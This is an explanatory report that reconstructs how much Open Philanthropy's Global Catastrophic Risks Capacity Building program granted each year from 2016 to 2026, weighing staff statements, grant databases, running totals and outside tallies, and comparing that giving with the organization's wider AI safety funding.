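# How much Open Philanthropy's capacity building program has granted, by year and as a share of AI safety funding

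## What the program funds and how its spending is counted

Open Philanthropy is an American funder that grew out of the giving of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its staff choose causes, investigate organizations that work on them and recommend grants. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. One of its programs, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, tries to increase the number of people working on global catastrophic risks, which are dangers that could do severe or irreversible harm to people worldwide, such as a pandemic or an AI system that nobody can control. Funders call this kind of spending field-building, to distinguish it from paying for the research itself.

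Asya Bergal, a member of the program's team, wrote in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the team gave away over $150 million in 2025. There seems to be no official series of totals for every year. Anyone who wants the history has to piece it together from records made for other purposes, which often disagree.

Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Chief executive Alexander Berger (2025) called it "our main funder" in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a staff member investigates a proposal, senior staff conditionally approve it, and the organization recommends the grant to a legal entity that can pay it. That entity may be the Good Ventures Foundation, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the National Philanthropic Trust. Coefficient Giving has donor-advised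 funds (charitable accounts whose holder recommends the gifts) at the latter two. The payer runs its own legal checks, but more than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have been funded, so in practice the program's staff decide. Because the grants can come from several payers, the accounts of any one may include only some of them.

### What the money buys

In July 2025, Open Philanthropy invited five kinds of application on its *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* page: projects that build capacity to address risks from advanced AI, programs and events on catastrophic risks or effective altruism, career changes, university student groups, and new university courses. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Bergal's list of the largest grantees includes MATS, which pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with mentors; BlueDot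 Impact, which runs courses; Constellation, a research center in Berkeley with its own fellowships; the events arm of the nonprofit FAR.AI; the career advisers 80,000 Hours; and the Centre for Effective Altruism.

The grants vary widely in size. Good Ventures' list of "Global Catastrophic Risks" grants includes three from May and June 2025: $350,000 for a summer fellowship at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, $954,911 for ML4Good's AI safety bootcamps, and $25,649,888 in general support for BlueDot.

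Some of this spending is not for AI safety. The Centre for Effective Altruism serves a movement that also cares about global poverty and farm animals, and a 2026 Coefficient Giving job advertisement, *Grantmakers & Senior Generalists, Global Catastrophic Risks*, described the program as supporting people who work on biosecurity as well as AI. Bergal says that "these days" the team is "mostly focused on AI", but she gives no percentage. "These days" suggests that the mix used to be different, so the present proportion may not hold for earlier years such as 2021. The $150 million is the total for the whole program, and AI safety received an unknown part of it.

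According to the same advertisement, the AI governance and biosecurity teams also do some field-building of their own, and the capacity building team often helps other teams with their grants. The total for all grants that look like AI field-building would therefore differ from the total the program granted, and each would include grants that the other leaves out.

### Changing names, and the split into funds

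The program began under the name Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism). "Longtermism" here refers to the aim of improving the far future, chiefly by reducing the risk of human catastrophe, and it distinguished the program from support for effective altruism on other grounds. For a while Open Philanthropy also used a longer label, "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction", under which it filed one set of grants to MATS. That label still appears in *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS 4.0* on Longterm Wiki, a website that reprints the funder's grant records. The program's present name, adopted later, doesn't mention effective altruism, though the program continued to fund it.

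The funder also replaced its single 2021 call for outreach projects with two calls for proposals, one for AI and one for effective altruism and other topics, according to its notice, copied on the Depression Center's page *Funding for Programs and Events on Global Catastrophic Risk, Effective Altruism*.

Under the name Coefficient Giving, the organization presents its grants by fund, and the program's grants fall under two funds. The *Navigating Transformative AI* page, as of November 2026, lists capacity building as one of that fund's four lines of work, alongside technical safety research, governance and policy, and projects that matter most if very powerful AI arrives soon. The *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* page, as of April 2026, describes a fund for work "that falls outside our dedicated AI and biosecurity funds", including support for the effective altruism movement. Read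 together, the two pages put AI field-building in the first fund and cross-cutting work in the second.

The program still has one team, which now recommends grants from both funds. The April page listed Eli Rose, the program's director, as the staff of the second fund. By November Ben Esche was among the leads of the AI fund, and Coefficient Giving's *Ben Esche* profile lists him as interim director of the capacity building program. Neither fund's total is the program's total, because the AI fund also pays for research and policy work, and the second fund leaves out the AI field-building that makes up most of what the team does.

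The fund pages define where such grants belong in principle, but they are less useful for classifying a particular older grant. A grant from 2022 keeps its 2022 label unless someone has since changed it.

### Four kinds of evidence

Staff statements, like Bergal's, are the best evidence for a year's total because staff can see internal records, including those of grants that aren't public. But these statements are rounded and irregular, and their wording can be ambiguous. "Gave away over $150M in 2025" might mean money promised that year or money paid out that year.

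The grants database is the public list of individual grants. In Good Ventures' version, the *Grants Database*, each entry has a title, recipient, topic, award date and amount to the dollar. Outsiders can build a yearly series only from this database, and most of the problems described below arise in doing so.

Running totals are the "given so far" figures on web pages. Subtracting an earlier total from a later one shows how much was granted in between only if both totals cover the same grants. The funder's totals do not. The figure fell from over $500 million on the program page in July 2025 to over $400 million on the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities page in April 2026, and a sum of past grants cannot fall unless its scope changes.

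Volunteers also make outside tallies, mostly from the database. Jacco Rubens (2025), in *Historical EA funding data*, combined the grant lists of several funders connected with effective altruism. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) compares funders of AI safety, and puts Coefficient Giving at about $400 million for 2025 by adding the public grants of the two funds described above. Any errors in the grant lists carry over into such tallies, which also reflect their compilers' choices. Rubens, for example, converts everything to 2025 dollars, which makes the totals for earlier years larger than in the database. From Open Philanthropy, the longtermist category in his main graphs includes only grants for AI, for biosecurity and pandemics, and for science that supports biosecurity. He counts grants filed under the capacity building program elsewhere, so the longtermist line is not a record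 of field-building.

### One grant, several yearly totals

How much a grant adds to a year's total depends on the counting method, as the FAR.AI grant of April 2025 shows. According to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)*, Open Philanthropy recommended $6,650,000 over two years for FAR.Futures, a set of events and outreach programs meant to build the fields of AI safety research and governance. Good Ventures lists the whole sum under the award date, 04/2025. Counted as a commitment, meaning money promised in a given year, the grant adds $6.65 million to 2025 and nothing to 2026. Spread evenly over two years, it adds about $3.3 million a year. If the two years began in April 2025, nine of the 24 months fall in that calendar year, so 2025 gets 9/24 × $6.65 million, or about $2.5 million.

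| Way of counting (estimates, in millions of dollars) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grant at award date | 6.65 | 0 | 0 |
| Half in each of two years | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0 |
| By month from April 2025 | 2.49 | 3.33 | 0.83 |

All of these are legitimate, but the choice matters when spending is growing or shrinking, or when large renewals fall close together. If the program made the same volume of two-year grants every year, the choice would hardly matter, because the money carried over from last year's grants would match the money carried from this year's grants into the next. Counting by award date shows growth early, and it can make spending appear to collapse in a year when the big grantees still had money left from the year before.

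An outsider cannot easily convert one series into the other, because the Good Ventures list has no column for a grant's length. They would have to read every grant's description, and even then the start date would be uncertain. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* explains that a grant normally takes effect when the last party signs, and that grantees can ask for more time or may have to return unused money. For most purposes the award date is the only practical choice, so yearly figures based on it measure commitments.

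Large single grants can also distort the yearly totals. The ten newest entries under "Global Catastrophic Risks" in the Good Ventures list run from March to June 2025 and add up to about $37.1 million, and BlueDot's $25.6 million grant makes up 69% of that. Rubens estimated the full-year 2025 total by scaling up the part of the year he judged complete. For the charity evaluator GiveWell, he doubled the first half. Doing the same with the program's grants would count BlueDot's grant as $51 million.

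### Late, revised and missing entries

Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* explains why a grant may appear late in the database. Staff draft a description, then the investigator and sometimes the grantee review it. Some grantees ask for a delay until they have made their own announcement, and there can also be a backlog. The database total for a recent year is therefore too low, and it rises for some time after the year ends.

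Some grants never appear. The same page lists safety, privacy and impact as reasons, and impact covers cases where publicity would help a grantee's political opponents. Open Philanthropy also groups some similar grants on one page, such as those in its fellowship for university organizers. This doesn't affect dollar totals, but it makes the number of entries lower than the number of grants.

Published amounts can also change. Open Philanthropy awarded £845,790, about $1.04 million at the time, to ARENA, a program that trains engineers for AI safety work. The award dates from January, but Open Philanthropy revised the amount in May 2025, according to a note in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)*. Copies of the database made in April and June could therefore give different totals for the same month.

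Copying grant data can also create gaps. When the *EA Grants Database* site opened in February 2026, a reader noticed that it had no Coefficient Giving grants after September, although the farm animal welfare fund's page listed newer ones. The site's maker fixed the gap. A month with no grants in a tally may therefore not mean that the funder made none.

### Categories and double counting

Grant labels are less consistent than the fund structure suggests. MATS is the clearest case, because the activity stayed the same while the label changed. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* records that Open Philanthropy filed its three grants for the third cohort, totaling $1,538,000, under risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy filed the next cohort's grants under the community-growing heading. Someone adding up the program's grants by label would conclude that it began funding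 MATS with the fourth cohort, when only the grants' place within Open Philanthropy had changed.

Other entries are labelled inconsistently. Good Ventures lists Kairos, which supports AI safety groups at universities, under AI risk, but BlueDot and ML4Good under global catastrophic risks. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has the reverse problem. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* labels a $4,132,488 grant "Global Catastrophic Risks", though the text of the grant assigns it to AI risk. A tally by label would count this $4.1 million of research support as field-building.

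Regranting, or giving money to another fund that then makes its own grants, causes a different error. If Coefficient Giving pays BlueDot and BlueDot passes part of the money on, as it began to do in 2026, a table that lists both as funders counts that part twice. The *AI safety funder bulletin* describes this overlap as too small to change the overall picture. Rubens tried to remove it by deleting Open Philanthropy grants that also appeared in the lists of GiveWell or of EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds. An earlier tally had dropped every GiveWell grant with Open Philanthropy among its donors, which he thought deleted too much because many of those grants had several donors. A total for the program alone avoids the problem if it counts only the first payment and not the regrants made from it.

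### Is half of 2025 missing?

A commenter under Rubens's post suggested that the database "may currently be missing as much as half" of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. The commenter was probably the forum user MHR, because Rubens thanks three people for extra data and the other two supplied different figures. The comment includes no calculation and refers to another discussion thread, so the estimate is second-hand, and "as much as" makes it an upper limit.

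Rubens raised Open Philanthropy's figures for 2024 and 2025 to allow for grants it had not yet published or never would publish, and warned that the new figures were "really not comparable with earlier years". Based on the additional data, he also withdrew his tentative conclusion that funding connected with effective altruism was falling overall.

This is probably consistent with Open Philanthropy's statement that it publishes "almost all" of its grants. The statement is about the number of grants and the comment is about dollars, so a few large unpublished grants could make up a large share of the money but a small share of the list. Delay likely explains a good deal as well, since the commenter looked at 2025 before that year's entries were up to date. Nobody outside the organization seems to know how much of the gap comes from delay and how much from grants that will never be published.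 The *AI safety funder bulletin*, written well into 2026, still has no figure for the unpublished grants.

The comment also covers AI, biosecurity and capacity building together. As an illustration, if the program had the same gap, the database would have shown about $75 million, half of the $150 million that Bergal reports. But its gap could well be smaller, because a program that mostly funds courses, fellowships and student groups may have less reason to keep grants private than one that funds political advocacy. For 2025, Bergal's statement is much better evidence of the program's spending than any sum from the database. The backlog for earlier years has had longer to clear, so there is no good reason to double those totals.

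## Growth from the first grants to 2022

Nick Beckstead began the program's grantmaking part-time in 2016. The first grants, about $2.4 million in total, went to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills ($1,035,000), to its summer program for students, SPARC ($304,000), and to Founders Pledge, which asks entrepreneurs to promise part of their wealth to charity ($1,032,947).

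Claire Zabel took over the program in early 2019. Her *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022) gives the program's commitments for each year since then and for the first ten weeks of 2022. An outside tally of public grants for building the effective altruism movement, published in June 2023 and revised that July, covers a longer period and has a separate column for the program.

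| Year | Commitments reported by staff ($ millions) | Change (calculated) | Public grants in the outside tally ($ millions) | Change (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | – | 2.4 | – |
| 2017 | – | – | 4.0 | +67% |
| 2018 | – | – | 14.8 | +270% |
| 2019 | about 17 | – | 8.8 | −41% |
| 2020 | about 26 | +53% | 13.8 | +57% |
| 2021 | about 60 | +131% | 33.8 | +145% |
| 2022 | over 65 by 10 March | – | 62.1 | +84% |

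The tally is a decent guide to how fast the program grew but a poor one to how much it gave. In the three full years that both series cover, it contains a fairly steady share of the amount Zabel reported (52%, 53% and 56%).

The 2018 spike is probably due to the timing of one large award. In March of that year, the Centre for Effective Altruism received $5 million for a new discretionary fund. Without that award, the 2018 total would be $9.8 million, and the fall in 2019 would be about 10% instead of 41%.

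### Where the other half went

Some of the gap comes from the compiler's choices. The program gave about $12 million to the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which makes its own grants, and the compiler counted that money under the fund rather than the program. But $8.4 million of that was from 2022, so this explains little of the gap in earlier years. The compiler also reduced grants to some research organizations by 40–60%, judging that only part of their work built the movement.

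Labels may explain a bit more of the gap. In 2021, Open Philanthropy filed three grants that look like the program's kind of work under "Global Catastrophic Risks", without the words "capacity building": $3,121,861 for research scholars at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, $1.5 million for education at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and $250,275 for high school courses on neural networks. If the compiler left them out, they explain $4.9 million of that year's $26.2 million gap.

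One late-published grant could explain nearly all of the rest or none of it. In December 2021 the program awarded the Effective Ventures Foundation, a federation of effective altruism organizations, money to buy, renovate and run Wytham Abbey, a conference venue in Oxford. Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation — Event Venue* gives the amount as $23,212,677. The grant was public by June 2023, when Open Philanthropy updated the figure, so the compiler could have included it in the July revision.

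It's unclear from the arithmetic whether the tally's $33.8 million for 2021 includes the venue. If it does, and also includes the $7.5 million recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2021)*, only $3.1 million is left for every other grant that year, which seems low. If it doesn't, adding the venue brings the tally to $57 million, very close to Zabel's $60 million, but it would be odd for the tally to include almost everything else in 2021 and only about half of the funding in 2019 and 2020. The dates make it somewhat more likely that the venue is included. If so, other unpublished or late grants probably make up much of the difference from Zabel's figure, as they may for 2019 and 2020.

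The grant for the venue was awarded in 2021, so it should be part of Zabel's $60 million for that year and would make up 39% of it. Without the venue, the total would have grown from $26 million to about $37 million, a 42% rise and slower growth than the year before. According to Effective Ventures' *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey*, the foundation later closed the project and decided to sell the property, with the proceeds going to charities and partly to its own costs. The database still lists the full amount as 2021 spending.

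### The largest grants, and a total for 2022

The venue grant was by far the largest in these years. The 2022 list has more grants of $4 million to $12 million, and many of them paid for offices, student programs or other grantmakers.

| Award date | Recipient and purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Effective Ventures Foundation, event venue | $23,212,677 |
| February 2021 | Centre for Effective Altruism, general support | $7,500,000 |
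| December 2022 | Effective Ventures Foundation, general support | $11,425,000 |
| August 2022 | Centre for Effective Altruism, coworking space at Harvard Square | $8,875,000 |
| February 2022 | Effective Altruism Funds, regranting over two years | $7,783,000 |
| March 2022 | Atlas Fellowship, scholarships and summer program for students | $5,000,000 |
| September 2022 | Centre for Effective Altruism, Infrastructure Fund regranting | $4,929,000 |
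| February 2022 | Early-career funding, various recipients | $4,830,145 |
| May 2022 | European Summer Program on Rationality, general support | $4,715,000 |
| September 2022 | Lightcone Infrastructure, general support | $4,500,000 |

Nobody seems to have published a staff figure for the whole of 2022. Extending Zabel's $65 million for ten weeks to a full year would give almost $340 million, which is surely far too much. She warned that the $65 million was partly due to a few unusually large grants, that key terms of some were not yet final, and that she was quite unsure what the full-year total would be.

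The program granted at least about $78.5 million in 2022. In an early copy of the database, made while the program still had its old name, the awards dated 2022 and filed under that name add up to $72.5 million. Two corrections account for the rest. The first raises the grant for translating material on effective altruism from $608,986 to $1,766,000, the amount Open Philanthropy later listed. The second adds the early-career funding in the table above, which was filed elsewhere even though its description, reprinted in Longterm Wiki's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future*, groups it with the work of growing the longtermist community. The sum still leaves out a general support grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism that Good Ventures dates to March 2022, so the real total is higher.

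Without the two regranting awards, which total $12.7 million, about $66 million remains. That is close to the $62.1 million in the outside tally, which mostly lists regranted money under the funds that passed it on.

Combining the two kinds of evidence gives a rough upper figure. In the early copy, awards dated January to March total $16.1 million, far less than the $65 million Zabel had already committed, so some of her commitments must have received later award dates or been left off the list. If none of the awards dated April to December were among her commitments, the year's total would be her $65 million plus the $57.6 million in those awards, or about $123 million. The estimate for 2022 is therefore roughly $80 million to $120 million, and unpublished grants could raise it.

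A second outside count fits this range if its growth rate is applied to the tally's figure for 2021. The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), which studies what donors underfund, found that the program's grants tripled from 2021 to 2022. Tripling the tally's 2021 figure gives $101 million. Tripling Zabel's $60 million gives $180 million, but CEARCH can't have started from her figure. Its own multiples for 2021–2023 would then add up to $360 million, more than the $299 million it reports for all of Open Philanthropy's giving in this area over those years, including grants by other teams.

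### Why the program grew

Zabel said that much more money had become available for longtermist projects, and she thought the team's usual grants would now be well above the funding bar, the level of expected benefit per dollar that a proposal must reach. She also knew the main grantees well by then. A grantmaker learns much less from a fifth evaluation of the same organization than from the first, and the fifth was unlikely to change the decision.

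She had some evidence that the earlier grants had worked. The team had asked people doing promising work on longtermist problems what had helped them get there, and enough of them named projects the program funded, some without being prompted, to suggest that the grants had helped. This evidence is useful but fairly weak, because people can't easily know whether they would have entered the field anyway.

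The team spent less time judging proposals and more time creating reasons for people to apply. It also began to favor grants that saved the time of people already committed to the field, even when those grants cost more. As an example, Zabel compared 80,000 Hours, which pays advisers to talk to people about their careers, with scholarships, which give people money to study or change direction. She thought direct payments such as scholarships usually achieve less per dollar but can achieve more per hour of staff work.

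Open Philanthropy made the direct payments through open calls, to which anyone who met the conditions could apply. Holden Karnofsky and Alexander Berger's *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* listed calls for undergraduates, early-career people, academics developing courses and organizers of student groups. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* reported that the organization had found hundreds of promising grants to individuals and small projects through open calls across its longtermist work.

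Four of the main schemes (early-career funding, undergraduate scholarships, the Century Fellowship and the University Organizer Fellowship) accounted for $10.4 million in 2022, or 13% of the $78.5 million above. Most of the money still went to organizations.

Funding for student groups also added to the growth, though some of it replaced money the program had been giving through an intermediary. In April 2022 the Centre for Effective Altruism ended its program for selected universities and handed that work to Open Philanthropy, which also took over most university groups from the Infrastructure Fund in August. The capacity building program then spent about $3.1 million on university organizers. By the outside tally's estimate, the Centre had spent between $500,000 and $2 million on them in 2021. Much of the Centre's budget already came from the capacity building program.

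Hiring probably mattered more. Zabel started alone, Bastian Stern and Eli Rose joined in 2020, and Asya Bergal joined in 2021. The team grew from one person to four while yearly commitments grew 3.5 times, about as expected if staff time was limiting grants. Zabel thought she should have hired faster, and expected that with more strong grantmakers the program could double its giving several more times.

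### What the dollar figures leave out

Zabel published her totals with a warning. She thought that even among grants that clear the funding bar, the best tenth did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth. If she is right, total funding could rise while the average good done per dollar fell. She also worried that the appeal of impressive numbers would lead her team to favor projects that spend a lot or reach large audiences over more targeted help for a few exceptional people.

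She reported the totals anyway because she believed they mostly tracked the growing number of projects worth funding. That is a judgment by the person who made the grants, and it can't be confirmed from the spending figures, which would look the same if the team had become less selective.

### A share of the movement's money

According to the outside tally, the program supplied $13.8 million of the $19.9 million in known funding for effective altruism movement-building in 2020, or 69%. Its share was 66% in 2021 and fell to 44% in 2022, or $62.1 million of $141.1 million, even though its own giving had nearly doubled. Counting the $8.4 million it sent through the Infrastructure Fund raises the 2022 share to 50%.

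The program's share fell in 2022 because of a new funder, the FTX Future Fund, which was financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at the exchange FTX. The fund made $43 million in movement-building grants that year, 30% of the total. Without them, the program's share would have been 63%, nearly the same as in 2021. These grants were part of the FTX Foundation's wider giving. *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* cites a Forbes figure of $160 million for everything the foundation had given by September 2022, and offers a guess that between half and 80% of it went to longtermist causes. CEARCH excludes FTX from its totals and still finds that funding for this kind of work rose from $109 million in 2021 to $193 million in 2022. Its totals are larger because it also counts work such as research on which causes to fund.

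The tally's compiler thought the Future Fund had probably led other funders to give more, and perhaps to accept weaker proposals. That may be true of the program later in the year, but it fits the first months less well, because the Future Fund was still taking applications in an open round when Zabel reported her $65 million. Even so, the general sense that money was plentiful came partly from Bankman-Fried's fortune, and Zabel's case for spending faster relied on it. FTX collapsed that November.

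## How spending changed after November 2022

As FTX was failing in November 2022, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and the capacity building program. Holden Karnofsky, who announced the pause, expected that if the FTX Foundation stopped funding its grantees, Open Philanthropy would have many more proposals to consider and would have to reject a larger share of them. Demand for funding was also rising because the longtermist community kept growing. Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but it had less to spend than a year earlier, partly because Meta's share price had fallen. Karnofsky said Meta stock was a smaller part of Moskovitz and Tuna's portfolio than some people assumed.

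During the pause, staff could still approve urgent grants that seemed very likely to pass a higher bar, especially small ones, and Open Philanthropy kept its existing promises to grantees. Its calls for applications stayed open, but staff delayed evaluating most applications. Karnofsky expected many applicants to wait about a month and then receive funding within three months. A pause like this mostly moves grants into the next year's total, whereas a higher bar can prevent them from being made.

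### Setting the higher bar

Karnofsky explained the new bar in Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023), published around the end of January. The pause had ended about a month earlier, having lasted less than two months.

To set the bar, team leads ranked nearly every longtermist grant of the previous 18 months, along with some grants from FTX-linked funders. They compared grants by asking which of two they would make if they could make only one, relying on rough impact estimates and intuition. They sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately, because a project's first million dollars can do much more good than the next million. Karnofsky merged the lists and divided the combined list into tiers.

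Karnofsky then needed to set a budget. If investments return 5% a year after inflation, a funder that spends about 8% of its starting capital every year runs out in about 20 years, and one that spends 5.5% runs out in about 50. That is $80 million or $55 million a year for every $1 billion of starting capital, which Karnofsky thought was not a huge difference. He assumed that longtermist work would eventually receive 30–50% of Open Philanthropy's money, and set spending at roughly half the level that would use up the capital in about 20 years, leaving room to grow.

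The new guidance was to fund everything in the top four tiers, and to fund the fifth tier under some conditions, for example when a grant took little time to investigate. About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had granted to longtermist projects in those 18 months would have fallen in the top four tiers, and about 70% in the top five. Karnofsky suggested 55% as a single estimate of the share that would have qualified under the new guidance.

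He still expected longtermist funding overall to be "flat or up" in the coming years, not to fall by 45%. The percentages describe old grants, and good projects that had lost other funding could replace those that no longer passed. The percentages also include AI and biosecurity grants, and he gave no separate figure for the capacity building program, whose grants could have done better or worse than average.

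### The fall in 2023

The program's spending probably fell for a year. CEARCH found that the program's grants tripled in 2022, then fell by a third in 2023, to twice the 2021 level. Total funding for this kind of work, excluding FTX, fell by 39% to $117 million, and CEARCH attributes most of the change to Open Philanthropy.

Of the money granted under the old bar, 40–70% would have passed the new one, so spending would have fallen by 30–60% if nothing replaced the rejected grants. The actual fall of one third is within that range, but this is weak evidence that the new bar caused it. The program had made some unusually large grants in 2022, and its spending might have dropped the next year under the old bar too.

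Early counts made 2023 grantmaking look far lower than it was. The outside tally's totals imply that its compiler had found only about $7 million in program grants for 2023 by mid-June. Some of the largest grantees received their money later in the year. Open Philanthropy's list of grants to 80,000 Hours includes two from October 2023, $4.25 million for general support and $2.4 million for marketing, and the Centre for Effective Altruism received grants in June and November. Publication delays may explain some of the remaining gap.

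CEARCH's multiples don't give a dollar total for 2023. The running totals on the program's web page help with that.

### Checking the decline against the running totals

Around May 2024, Open Philanthropy's program page reported over 1,080 grants and over $350 million given. The estimate below subtracts from the $350 million the money already accounted for by 10 March 2022, when Zabel reported her commitments.

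| Step (estimates, in millions of dollars) | Amount |
|---|---|
| Public grants, 2016–2018, from the outside tally | 21 |
| Commitments Zabel reported, 2019 to 10 March 2022 | 168 |
| Total by 10 March 2022 | 189 |
| Running total in about May 2024 | over 350 |
| Left for the 26 months in between | at least 161 |
| The same, per year | about 75 |

On average, the program gave more per year in this period than the $60 million it committed in 2021. But the average covers 26 months, including most of 2022, so it could hide a year of low spending.

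Combining this sum with CEARCH's one-third fall gives a best guess of about $120 million in 2022 and $80 million in 2023. The program had committed about $124 million by the end of 2021. Adding the estimates for 2022 and 2023, plus $27 million for the first four months of 2024 at the 2023 pace, brings the total to $351 million, almost exactly the figure on the page. If the program had given only $80 million in 2022, the bottom of the range estimated earlier, a one-third fall would put 2023 at $53 million. That would leave $93 million for the first four months of 2024, which is hard to believe.

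If that is right, much of the apparent decline comes from the first ten weeks of 2022, when the program committed $65 million. It committed the other $55 million over the rest of the year, an annual rate of about $68 million, which is slower than the pace in 2023.

By July 2025, Open Philanthropy reported over 1,310 grants and over $500 million on its page. If it rounds the dollar totals down to the nearest $50 million, the earlier total was $350–400 million and the later one was $500–550 million. The program therefore gave $100–200 million in about 15 months, or $80–160 million a year. The low end matches 2023 and the high end is twice as much, so neither suggests that the decline continued.

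The average grant also grew. The roughly 230 grants added in those 15 months averaged between $430,000 and $870,000, compared with $320,000 to $370,000 for all earlier grants.

Several things could upset these sums:

- **Rounding:** The $50 million step is a guess from two figures. If the page rounds down to the nearest $10 million instead, the program gave $140–160 million in the 15 months, or about $110–130 million a year.
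- **Late or missing entries:** Zabel's totals include grants that never reached the database. If the page counts only published grants, the sum subtracts too much, and the program gave more than $161 million in the 26 months.
- **Reclassified grants:** If Open Philanthropy moved old grants into the program, the running total would rise without any new giving, and the estimates for later years would be too high.

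### From 2024 to 2026

There doesn't seem to be a published total for the program in 2024, but two other figures give a rough idea. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organization committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and field-building. Berger's review of 2024 put technical AI safety research at roughly $50 million, which leaves about $118 million for field-building and security. Berger also mentions roughly $25 million for benchmarks that test what AI agents can do. If he didn't include that in the $50 million, about $93 million is left.

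Most of the remainder was probably field-building, because Berger says that no one on staff was clearly responsible for AI information security in recent years. The remainder isn't quite the program's total, though. Other teams may have made some of the field-building grants, and the figure may leave out the program's grants to the effective altruism movement.

| Year | Program's giving (estimates, in millions of dollars) | Basis |
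|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 120 | Running total of about May 2024, combined with CEARCH's multiples |
| 2023 | about 80 | The same |
| 2024 | perhaps 90–120 | AI total published in 2026, less technical research as reported in 2025 |
| 2025 | over 150 | Bergal's statement |
| 2026 | unknown | No separate figure |

These estimates suggest that spending fell by about a third for roughly a year, recovered partly or fully in 2024, and reached a record in 2025. The data Rubens collected are broadly consistent with this. A commenter on his post calculated that giving in his "Meta" category, which covers several funders, was 21% lower in 2024 than in 2022. CEARCH's total had fallen 39% by 2023, so the two figures together hint at some recovery in 2024, although they cover different funders and Rubens adjusted his data for inflation.

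The database has also become less useful for checking recent years. Berger says it generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures. Those other donors supplied about 15% of what Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, the organization wrote a summary page for most grants only until mid-2025, so outsiders have less information for deciding whether a newer grant paid for field-building or research.

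### Larger renewals and exit grants

Two grants totaling $48.8 million made up about a quarter to a half of the $100–200 million estimated for the 15 months between the two running totals. This assumes that the July total already included the larger one, the $25.6 million for BlueDot in June 2025. Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (EVF, May 2024)* lists the other at $23,153,562, an amount that Open Philanthropy revised in April 2025.

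Other established grantees also received more. General support for 80,000 Hours rose from $4.25 million in October 2023 to $6.6 million in October 2024, and its marketing grants rose from $2.4 million in 2023 to $2.7 million in 2025. MATS also continued to receive funding and was training more than 100 researchers a year by the time of Berger's review.

An even larger award shows how hard it has become to separate field-building from research. In September 2025, FAR.AI received a three-year grant of $28,675,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. The grant pays for a bigger technical research team, a governance team, and a new internship and fellowship program. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under AI risk, so the fellowships don't appear in any total for the capacity building program.

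Meanwhile, the program was ending its support for some groups. Karnofsky had said in 2023 that he expected more of this than usual, and that Open Philanthropy tried to give organizations time to plan. It does this with exit grants, final payments that let a group keep operating while it looks for other money. Open Philanthropy gave $582,000, about a year's operating funds, to FABRIC, which runs the European Summer Program on Rationality and had received one of the largest grants of 2022. Good Ventures lists an April 2025 exit grant of $916,374 to Non-Trivial, which runs a fellowship for teenagers.

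Both groups worked with teenagers, which may reflect a shift away from the youngest audiences, but two grants are too few to establish that. Exit grants add to spending in the year they are awarded, and spending falls only later, when they aren't renewed. The two above total $1.5 million, which is very little compared with the new grants. Open Philanthropy also made an exit grant to the Center for AI Safety, but it doesn't belong in these totals because it came from the AI program.

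### Why the successor fund shows only 250 grants

In April 2026, Coefficient Giving's page for its Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund listed over 250 grants and over $400 million. The old program page had listed over 1,000 more grants nine months earlier. The new count is lower mainly because the division into funds put the program's AI field-building outside this fund.

The change of scope doesn't fully explain the numbers. The number of grants fell by about 80%, but the dollar total fell by only about 20%. If no new grants had been added, and with the same guess about rounding, the missing grants would average about $50,000 to $140,000 each. That is typical of scholarships and support for student groups, but far too small if the missing grants include many like BlueDot's.

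Coefficient Giving may have left many of the larger, older grants in this fund, or combined small ones into single entries. Large grants made after July 2025 could also have replaced some of the money that moved to the AI fund.

### Growth across the organization

The program's recovery was part of a much larger expansion. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that the organization directed over $1 billion in 2025 and increased its total giving by more than half. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building more than doubled, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. In its 2026 update, Coefficient Giving said it expected to commit over $1 billion to these areas that year. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

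No published figure separates field-building from technical safety and security. For 2025, subtracting the program's $150 million leaves roughly $200 million for technical safety and security, assuming the larger total counts all of the program's grants as field-building. The same subtraction for 2024 leaves about $50–75 million. Technical work therefore seems to have grown much faster than field-building, which fits Berger's view that Open Philanthropy had spent too slowly on technical research and was "playing catchup".

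For 2026, even this rough subtraction is impossible. The largest grant the update mentions is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Another gives Redwood Research, a technical lab, more than $70 million over two years. Both mainly pay for research. A smaller grant of $10 million looks much more like field-building. It helps the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The tripling of the combined total therefore doesn't show that the program's own spending tripled.

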